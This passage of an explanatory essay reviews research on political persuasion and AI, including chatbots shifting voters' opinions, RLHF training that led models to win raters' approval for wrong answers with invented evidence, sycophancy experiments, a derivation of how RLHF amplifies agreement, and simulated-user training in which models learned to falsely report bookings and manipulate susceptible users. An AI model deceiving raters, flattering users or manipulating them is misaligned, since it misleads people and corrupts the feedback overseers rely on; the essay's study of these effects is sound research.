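Strong party loyalty would explain much of both sets of results. Nemčok and colleagues argue that when a loyal voter's party adopts a policy she dislikes, it is much easier for her to change her mind about that policy than to find a new party. Her loyalty also makes it hard for the other party's canvassers to win her over. Campaigns have more influence in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where she cannot simply follow the party label on the ballot.

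A vote is therefore weak evidence that the voter wanted each policy in the party's programme. It may also depend on shaping that a canvassing experiment would miss. For example, a party might have 100 voters, 20 of whom oppose a planned cut strongly enough to leave. If the leader announces the cut and persuades 12 of them to accept it, the party keeps 92 votes instead of 80, so the produced share is 12/92, or 13%. A comparison of the party's votes before and after the announcement would show only a loss of eight.

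Nobody knows how large this effect is in real elections. Most people who received Broockman and Butler's letters did not change their minds, yet the letters did not reduce approval, so perhaps few voters would have left anyway. The Finnish researchers excluded people who changed parties, but only 30 respondents had moved from the government's side to the opposition. They did not observe how anyone voted at the next election.

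A party may have guided its supporters' opinions for decades before a canvasser visits them. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments and retained the information they care about, so one more visit adds little. An experiment that withholds the visit leaves the earlier influence in place, much as switching off X's algorithm did.

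Opposition may also explain part of the difference. No opponent answered the state legislators' letters, and early campaign contact reaches voters before they have heard much from the other side. By the autumn both sides are campaigning. Kalla and Broockman argue that their estimate of zero effect does not come from two campaigns cancelling each other out, because an opponent could not have known which voters were in the treatment group and responded only to them. This is right about individual contacts, but both groups of voters had already heard from both parties, which Kalla and Broockman themselves give as one reason further contact fails. Their experiments cannot show what would happen if one party stopped campaigning altogether. They acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up to something important.

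Cues from two parties, however, need not cancel out. If each party's supporters follow their own leaders in opposite directions, average opinion may hardly change while the groups move further apart. A national average would then hide the parties' influence, as total sales did in the example of the two bottled-water brands.

### AI models as political persuaders

A campaign can use an AI model to argue with each voter individually. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such conversations with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 models instructed to change their opinion, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a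 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points.

Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Giving them information about the participant added less than one point. The advantage of using facts counts against Schumpeter's view that political persuasion succeeds to the extent that it avoids rational argument. It also contrasts with the results of the legislators' long letters, though a letter is easier to ignore than a model that answers objections.

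But Schumpeter also expected effective political information to be "adulterated or selective", and the accuracy results support this. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive. More probably, models make more errors when they produce as many supporting facts as they can.

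To optimise directly for persuasion, the researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need one of the largest models to be this persuasive. Across the open models, the procedure also reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

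These experiments measured opinions on issues, which party leaders can also shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied candidate preference in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), with experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A model argued for one of the two leading candidates, and it shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in the American experiment, about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

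Those 3.9 points measure a change in average preference, not the share of Trump's voters who switched. A voter whose strong preference for Trump weakens slightly will still vote for him. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. Accuracy was again a problem, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, that the models were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

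Much of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for a median of ten months. By then, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen to 14% of its original size but was still detectable, while the effect of the expert human persuaders no longer was. A campaign could presumably talk to people again, as parties do, but these results do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

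Models can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, that used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

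The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructions to give information about the issue were among the most effective for changing opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already had. Similarly, Working America's canvassers raised turnout without changing many votes. If a minister receives a petition with twice the usual number of signatures, the campaign may therefore have found a better way to collect them without any increase in public support.

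All of these participants agreed to take part in a study, and the British ones were paid. Outside a study, most people may not choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. If 5% of voters did, and the conversations had the average effect of 9.4 points, opinion across the electorate would move by about half a point. After a month, 40% of that would remain, or about a fifth of a point. The shift would be larger if people came to rely on such conversations for most of their political information, or smaller if both sides used them and partly cancelled each other out.

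Viewers cannot talk back to an AI-made advertisement as they can to a chatbot. In the 2025 experiments, participants who only read a 200-word message by an AI model moved by about seven points, less than those who had a conversation. But they read it as part of a paid survey, without a rival message beside it. A campaign that uses AI to produce mailers or videos more cheaply can send out more of them, but Kalla and Broockman's results give little reason to think that an additional mailer late in a general election will change many votes.

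## Measuring what AI outputs do to the people who rate them

The chatbots that argued with voters had instructions to change people's opinions. A model trained on human ratings has no such instructions, but its ratings will rise if it either becomes more accurate or makes mistakes that are harder to spot. To separate these two causes, researchers need a task where they already know the right answer.

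Wen and colleagues, whose model invented statistics about open-access journals, used two such tasks in 2024. Their models had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and were small even then. The exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the design is worth following closely because it held answer quality fixed.

### Wrong answers that raters came to accept

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and writing an argument for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had already established the right option. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

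Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers to judge the reading answers and kept 35 after a trial phase that removed the least accurate, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. To judge the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students. The remaining raters were therefore probably more careful than average. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, which they could run and test, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They said how confident they were that each output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

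The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs with different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

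Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Training run | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | Rater false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

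The false positive rate is how often raters accepted a wrong output as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each reading question had just two options, the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times, so the difference in approval before and after training came from the argument. The programming comparison is less clean because two wrong programs can fail in different ways, and one may be closer to working.

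In the first run, the raters ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the raters had not become lazier. The effect was also widespread, with the error rate rising for 71% of raters in the first run, 76% in the second and 90% in the third.

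The trained reading model tended to produce more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed more of the few tests raters tried.

Approval is a poor guide to how much worse the raters' judgment became. In the first run, approval rose by 6.0 points and the raters' error rate by 15.6. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, approved wrong answers must have risen by 10.8 points as a share of all answers, while approved right answers fell by 4.8. These changes partly cancelled out in the approval figure.

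### How many raters the training won over

Wen and colleagues do not report a persuasion rate, but their figures imply one. Every rater saw the model's output, so the rate is the rise in the false positive rate divided by the share of raters who would have rejected the wrong answer before training:

Task-specific reward model: (65.1 − 41.0) / (100 − 41.0) = 24.1 / 59.0 = 41%

General reward model: (70.2 − 46.7) / (100 − 46.7) = 23.5 / 53.3 = 44%

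Of every 100 raters who saw a wrong answer in the first run, 59 would have rejected it with the earlier model's argument. Training changed about 24 of those 59 rejections to approvals, after subtracting any changes in the other direction. The equivalent share for programming is 26%. The produced share, which is the rise in the false positive rate divided by the new rate, is 37% and 33% for the reading runs and 38% for programming. So more than a third of the approvals that wrong answers received in the first run resulted from the training.

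These estimates are rough because the false positive rates come from about 100 wrong answers per task. If each answer received one verdict, chance could move the 24.1-point rise by about 13 points in either direction, and the persuasion rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 64%. At least for reading, we can be more confident that the false positive rate rose than about how much it rose. The programming result is weaker because it comes from only ten raters.

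The rates also depend on the comparison with the earlier model. That model had learned to imitate arguments written for the same kind of task, and raters already approved more than 40% of its wrong answers. No group judged the options without an argument, so the experiment cannot show how much of the approval was due to the arguments.

The study also doesn't show that the training changed what anyone wanted. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and presumably would have withdrawn their approval if they had seen the answer key, so the change was in their beliefs about which answers were correct.

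Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions used in the main experiment. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. On the reading task, this reward gave the model no incentive to write better arguments, and raters often said they were unsure. Approval rose more for models that had not improved than for models that had, so a developer choosing between them by approval would have picked the wrong one.

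This comparison also helps with a doubt about whether the model could see the passage in the reading task. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and the options as the model's input, but not the passage. Without the passage, the model would have had little chance of becoming more accurate, so training might have improved its arguments because there was little else to improve. But Wen and colleagues also describe the model selecting fragments of the passage as evidence, and training on true correctness did make it more accurate, though perhaps less than would be possible in ordinary use.

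The three-minute time limit also matters, because the passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Raters had to rely heavily on the argument, and readers with more time might have caught many of the errors. However, Wen and colleagues note that anonymous visitors who compare chatbots online often spend only about a minute.

A current model would get most of these questions right, so it would argue for fewer wrong answers. But people now use models for much harder work, where a rater may struggle to find a mistake even with plenty of time. Results from 7-billion-parameter models cannot show which of these changes matters more.

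A correct answer can also lower a rating. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and one less so. One participant believed that a model could not be overfitting (learning accidental details of its training data) because it had only six features. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed, the participant kept the misconception and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the disagreement. Another participant did worse with the highly sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions. But as a group, the participants thought the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and improved their work more.

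### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a relative can't look up the correct answer, and she probably hopes to hear that she was right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this situation with 2,405 Americans.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the forum's members. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

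People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right than people who talked to the other chatbot. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the responses 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again, by 0.61 points. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in those disputes also wrote a letter to the other person, in which 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one.

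The article reports the greater willingness to return as a 13% increase, but the plain difference in ratings is the better figure for a scale like this one, as it was for the Danish voters' attitudes.

These experiments compared two extremes. In the live conversations, one version of the chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral version, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in ratings came from the appeal of support and how much from the unpleasantness of condemnation.

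Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did when the team tested them in 2025, so their critical chatbot was the more unusual of the two. Across 11 models, the team found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The team concludes that sycophancy distorts judgment. This is fair for the imagined disputes, where the Reddit community's verdict provides a standard, although that verdict can also be wrong. It is less clear for the real conflicts, which the team chose for their ambiguity. Some of those participants may have done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot may have made them feel guilt they did not deserve. The experiment shows that participants' view of themselves depended on which chatbot they got, so that view is weak evidence of who was right.

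Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper reported only the live conversations and one of the experiments with imagined disputes, with 1,604 participants. Its main results for these studies essentially match the published article's. The experiment added for publication gave everyone AI-written replies but told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies higher and trusted them more, but the supposed author made no significant difference to how much a supportive reply changed people's judgment.

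Someone can therefore rate a source lower without becoming less open to its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found the same pattern when researchers warned people about the chatbot. If trust ratings fell after a company added a warning, that would not show that the warning had protected anyone.

### Tone, flattery and length

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether people like sycophantic answers for their friendly manner rather than their agreement. They gave participants the same advice in either a warm, personal tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship, and it had little effect on how they rated the reply. The one exception in the published article was that agreement raised participants' belief in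 the AI's integrity less when the tone was warm. The preprint had reported a similar effect on their willingness to return to the AI, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

Obvious flattery can make users trust a model less. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*) varied whether a model complimented users and whether it changed its position to match theirs. Changing position made a complimentary model seem less authentic and less trustworthy, but made a model with a neutral tone seem more so. Users may treat agreement from a neutral model as an independent judgment but recognise it as flattery when it comes with compliments.

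*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a similar distinction in how people perceived chatbots. Trust was lower when people found a chatbot obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34, and higher when they found it excited, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25. These correlations don't establish that obsequiousness lowers trust, because people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to see its politeness as grovelling. But they are a reason not to treat sycophancy as one quality that always raises ratings.

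Warmth may still matter in other settings. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* bases the finding in its title on a trust game in which 400 Americans played for small amounts of real money with a supposed AI agent or human. The game measures trust by what people did with money rather than what they said on a questionnaire. It also differs considerably from asking a chatbot for advice, since a player has to guess whether the other party will return a favour.

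Length could also raise a rating without making an answer better. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 research in which a model trained on people's upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. They also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or verbose. To estimate how much length adds to a human rating, researchers would need to give raters short and long versions of the same answer, as Cheng and colleagues did with tone.

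### Comparisons with an ordinary chatbot

Most people will never use a chatbot instructed to condemn them, so a comparison with an unmodified chatbot is more useful for deciding whether to trust ordinary ratings.

A Korean article by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in October 2026. The 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that developed their own ideas further.

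The unmodified model had about the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and the effort people put into thinking. Lee does not give effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much enjoyment users would lose if a company made its chatbot more challenging. The validating version would get better ratings if the company asked users whether they liked the chatbot, but it might get worse ones if the company asked what they had learned.

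*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a standard chatbot with three modified versions, one "objective" and two sycophantic to different degrees. Participants gave the objective version the lowest ratings for satisfaction and respect, and trusted it less than the standard one. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the standard version. The standard version also had higher average satisfaction and trust than either sycophantic version. Making it more sycophantic did not make people like it more, perhaps because it was already fairly sycophantic.

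People averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective version of the chatbot and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one, which is practically the same. A company that used conversation length as its signal would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

People who rate only one chatbot may not know how others would compare. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

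That choice may be honest. Someone who picks the most sympathetic chatbot because she wants sympathy has told the company something true about what she wants. But it would be a mistake to treat her choice as a judgment of the quality of the advice, since that wasn't why she made it.

### Five days with the same adviser

All of these ratings came soon after a short conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationship topics with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between days. For a second, it received summaries of the earlier conversations. For a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality.

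Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect on how they judged the chatbot. All three groups felt about equally close to it and found it about equally competent and useful. In a test at the end, participants were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from a personalised chatbot. After the first session, people in the two personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice. The chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember at that point, so the instructions to personalise its replies may have caused this.

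Repeated use was associated with larger changes. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.15 points a session, or roughly 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Participants also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice. But their ratings of the appropriateness of its responses stayed flat.

The group without personalisation is the most informative because its chatbot did not change. It had no memory of the participant and received no further training, yet people found it more competent each day. The change seems to have been in the people rating it. A company that compared first-day ratings of a new chatbot with regular users' ratings of an old one could easily conclude that the old one was better when the two were equally good.

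The change need not be a mistake, since people may have learned to ask better questions or found that earlier advice had worked. The topic also changed daily, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better. About a tenth of those who finished the first session dropped out, and the analysis covers only people who completed all five. Above all, every group used a chatbot, so the study had no control group for repeated use itself. The random assignment therefore gives much stronger support to the conclusion that personalisation made little difference than to the conclusion that repeated use made a large one.

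Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking other people for advice. After five days, the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than at the start. The group with the questionnaire-based profile did not show this drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal data may seem more obviously like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they did not test this.

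If chatbots make people less comfortable turning to each other, return visits become harder to interpret. A user may come back because the advice was good, or because asking a friend now feels harder. Her visits would look the same in the company's records, although in the second case her opinion of the chatbot might not have improved.

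## Testing whether training rewards a model for swaying its raters

Training rewards a model for swaying its raters only if the answers that sway them more also score higher than the alternatives. People who used the same chatbot for five days rated it higher each day, although nobody had changed it. Suppose a developer had been training the chatbot on those ratings, and familiarity raised the rating of every possible answer by the same amount. Familiarity would then have swayed the raters without affecting the training, because training responds only to differences between the answers' scores.

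Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact condition of this kind for agreement with a user's false belief. Agreeing with someone is not the same as changing her mind, but Cheng and colleagues found that it can make her surer she is right. The derivation also works for other behaviours.

### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues start from a base model, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt with some probability p(y). A reward model gives the answer a score r(y). Training looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average score without moving too far from the old ones. In the standard version, it maximises

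(average of r under q) − (1/β) × KL(q, p)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and it is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how hard training pursues the score. When β is large, moving away from the base model costs little. The solution is

q*(y) = p(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × r) over the base model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by rewriting the quantity that training maximises as (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(q, q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q equals q*.

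Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, w = e^(β × r), and rescales the results. A general rise in ratings has no effect, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, the rate of agreement is E[A], where E is an average over the base model's answers. After training, it is E[A × w] / E[w]. Subtracting one from the other gives

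change in agreement = (E[A × w] − E[A] × E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / Z

Since Z is always positive, training raises agreement exactly when Cov(A, w) is positive. This happens when, among the base model's own answers, those that agree have a higher average weight (the exponentially weighted reward) than the others. For agreement to rise across a whole set of prompts, the average of the per-prompt changes must be positive.

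If β is small, e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change is roughly β × Cov(A, r). Agreement then rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

The same derivation works for properties other than agreement. For example, A could mark answers that contain an invented statistic, or answers that would change a typical rater's mind.

But the condition shows only that a behaviour is correlated with a high score. If agreeing answers tend to be longer, and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, training will make agreement more common even if agreement itself does not raise the score. To test whether it does, a researcher has to compare agreeing and correcting answers of the same length and tone.

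### A worked example

Suppose that a base model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time. Agreeing answers score 1 and correcting answers score 0.5. At β = 1 the weights are e^1 = 2.72 and e^0.5 = 1.65, so the new rate of agreement is

(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1.65) = 52%

At β = 3 the weights are 20.09 and 4.48, and agreement rises to 75%. The only difference is that training optimizes more strongly for the same reward model's scores.

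Working with odds gives these figures more quickly. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. The odds start at 2 to 3, and multiplying them by e^1.5, or 4.48, gives about 3 to 1.

The starting rate matters too. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, training would raise this to about 4% at β = 3 and to 60% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect practically disappears when the base model is confident of the right answer, which holds for moderate training but not at β = 10. Only a model that never agreed would be safe at every β, because reweighting can't create answers that the base model never gives. A real model is less predictable, since training on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

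Some developers use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. In this example, the chosen draft would agree with the user unless every draft corrected her. With four drafts, agreement is 87% likely (1 − 0.6^4). The result depends on which kind of answer scores higher, and no longer on the size of the gap.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

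In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time. So a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to make a model agree with a false belief three times out of four.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter here. For these pairs, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference between the mean scores it gives agreeing and correcting answers. If it can't, agreeing answers still get the higher mean score as long as the raters' bias toward them is large compared with the errors in the fit.

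Agreement can have a lower mean log-odds score than correction even when raters choose it more often. Suppose that four fifths of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 52% of all comparisons, but the fawning answers score so low that the mean score for agreement is 0.42 below the mean for correction. Very light training, at β = 0.1, reduces agreement slightly, from 40% to 39.5%. At β = 1, training almost eliminates the fawning answers and favours the tactful ones, so agreement rises to 50%, whereas a developer who checked only the mean scores would have predicted a fall.

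Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake because they find it kinder or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that training on such ratings therefore produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgments. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a particularly risky training signal, because users always rate answers to their own prompts.

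### A penalty for agreement

If the reward is biased towards agreement, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty λ that stops training from raising agreement with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(m1 / m0)

Here m1 is the average weight of agreeing answers and m0 is the average weight of correcting ones. If m1 is smaller than m0, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, m1/m0 is e^(0.5 × β), so the penalty λ is 0.5 for every β. With this penalty, both kinds of answer score 0.5, and agreement stays at 40%. In the example with the fawning answers, the penalty depends on β and is zero at β = 0.1 but 0.40 at β = 1.

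Shapira and colleagues prove that this method leaves the model closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other way of keeping agreement from rising. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of whatever else the training achieved. But keeping agreement from rising is a modest goal, since the model in the example still agrees with a false belief 40% of the time.

The penalty also requires a developer to know that the user's belief is false and to detect when an answer endorses it. An answer can endorse a belief through the facts it includes or omits, and training would favour endorsements that the detector missed. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps average agreement from rising but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. They tested neither version,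 but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophancy when they used the adjusted reward to choose among drafts.

### Evidence from reward models and training stages

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used quiz questions with a user's wrong guess or objection added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting any mistake. They then scored all 128 answers with publicly available reward models.

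The reward models gave agreement a higher mean score than correction on about 30–40% of prompts, and favoured correction on most. The rate of favouring agreement was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when she suggested one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, rightly concludes from the research that whether RLHF increases or decreases sycophancy depends on bias in the comparison data.

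The researchers also had a different model write several drafts and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more drafts increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had the higher mean score and reduced it on the others. An RLHF-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic overall than the version before RLHF.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than it looks. Some of the gap could be a reward for style, because answers written to support the user may also be more enthusiastic or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

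Another way to find out what training added is to test a model at each stage of its development. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the released one. They used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each version gave to every answer option.

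Sometimes the prompt contained a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the claimed option, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Training on human preferences cannot have caused this, because base models have not had that training.

In other tests, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. So giving way to an objection seems to come from later training, but not only from training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and less after preference training.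 In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave way more after each stage.

Yao and colleagues compared models at equal levels of certainty because training also makes models much surer of their answers. When a claim appeared in the prompt, released models often changed their answers less than their base models did, even though the claim influenced them just as much. Counting only changed answers would have wrongly suggested that training made them harder to influence. The main tests used small models that answered with a single letter, so the results may not hold for large models that can reason before answering.

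### Frozen reward models and live feedback

A reward model is frozen if the developer fits it to ratings collected beforehand and doesn't update it while training the language model. Nothing the language model writes can change those ratings, so training can only exploit weaknesses already in them. This can still be harmful, as when Wen and colleagues' reading model became better at defending wrong answers.

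With live feedback, the developer collects new ratings of the trained model, trains it again on them, and repeats the process. The model's answers can now affect the people whose ratings will train the next version.

In the worked example, suppose the developer trains three times at β = 1, each time starting from the latest model. If raters' preferences stay the same, agreement rises from 40% to 52%, then 64%, then 75%. A single round at β = 3 would also end at 75%, so repetition alone makes no difference. But if users get used to agreement and come to resent corrections, so that the gap in scores widens from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1, agreement reaches 86%, with the additional 11 points coming from the change in their preferences.

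Live feedback can also correct itself. If users instead tire of flattery, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to zero, agreement stops rising at 59%. A frozen reward model would have kept rewarding flattery.

A developer can check whether users' judgments are changing by asking them to compare the same pair of old answers in every round. If their choices drift, the answers can't be the cause.

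Even with live feedback, training does not necessarily reward a model for changing its future judges. An ordinary update credits each answer with its own rating. If an answer also makes the user more lenient next month, the benefit goes to next month's answers. The change in the user is then a side effect, though it still affects later training. Training rewards this change if later ratings count towards earlier answers, as when a developer scores a whole conversation or trains for satisfaction over several months. The same applies if a company tests two models for months and keeps the one whose users end up happier. Carroll and colleagues have analysed such incentives formally.

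Live feedback is already used to train commercial systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that decided which of GPT-5's models should answer a message was "continuously trained on real signals". These included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness, which should be harder to influence with a persuasive answer.

### Training on simulated users

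In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied repeated training on user ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. The users discussed personal problems, asked for help with a booking or advice about a risky decision, or raised political questions.

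The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward some bad behaviour, such as encouraging a harmful choice or falsely reporting that a booking had succeeded. They first trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It had gone through safety training and at first rarely behaved badly, except in some conversations about risky decisions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

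Users discussing personal problems seemed unlikely to all reward a model for encouraging a harmful choice, so the researchers ran versions of those conversations in which only some did and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to behave harmfully towards them and properly towards nearly everyone else.

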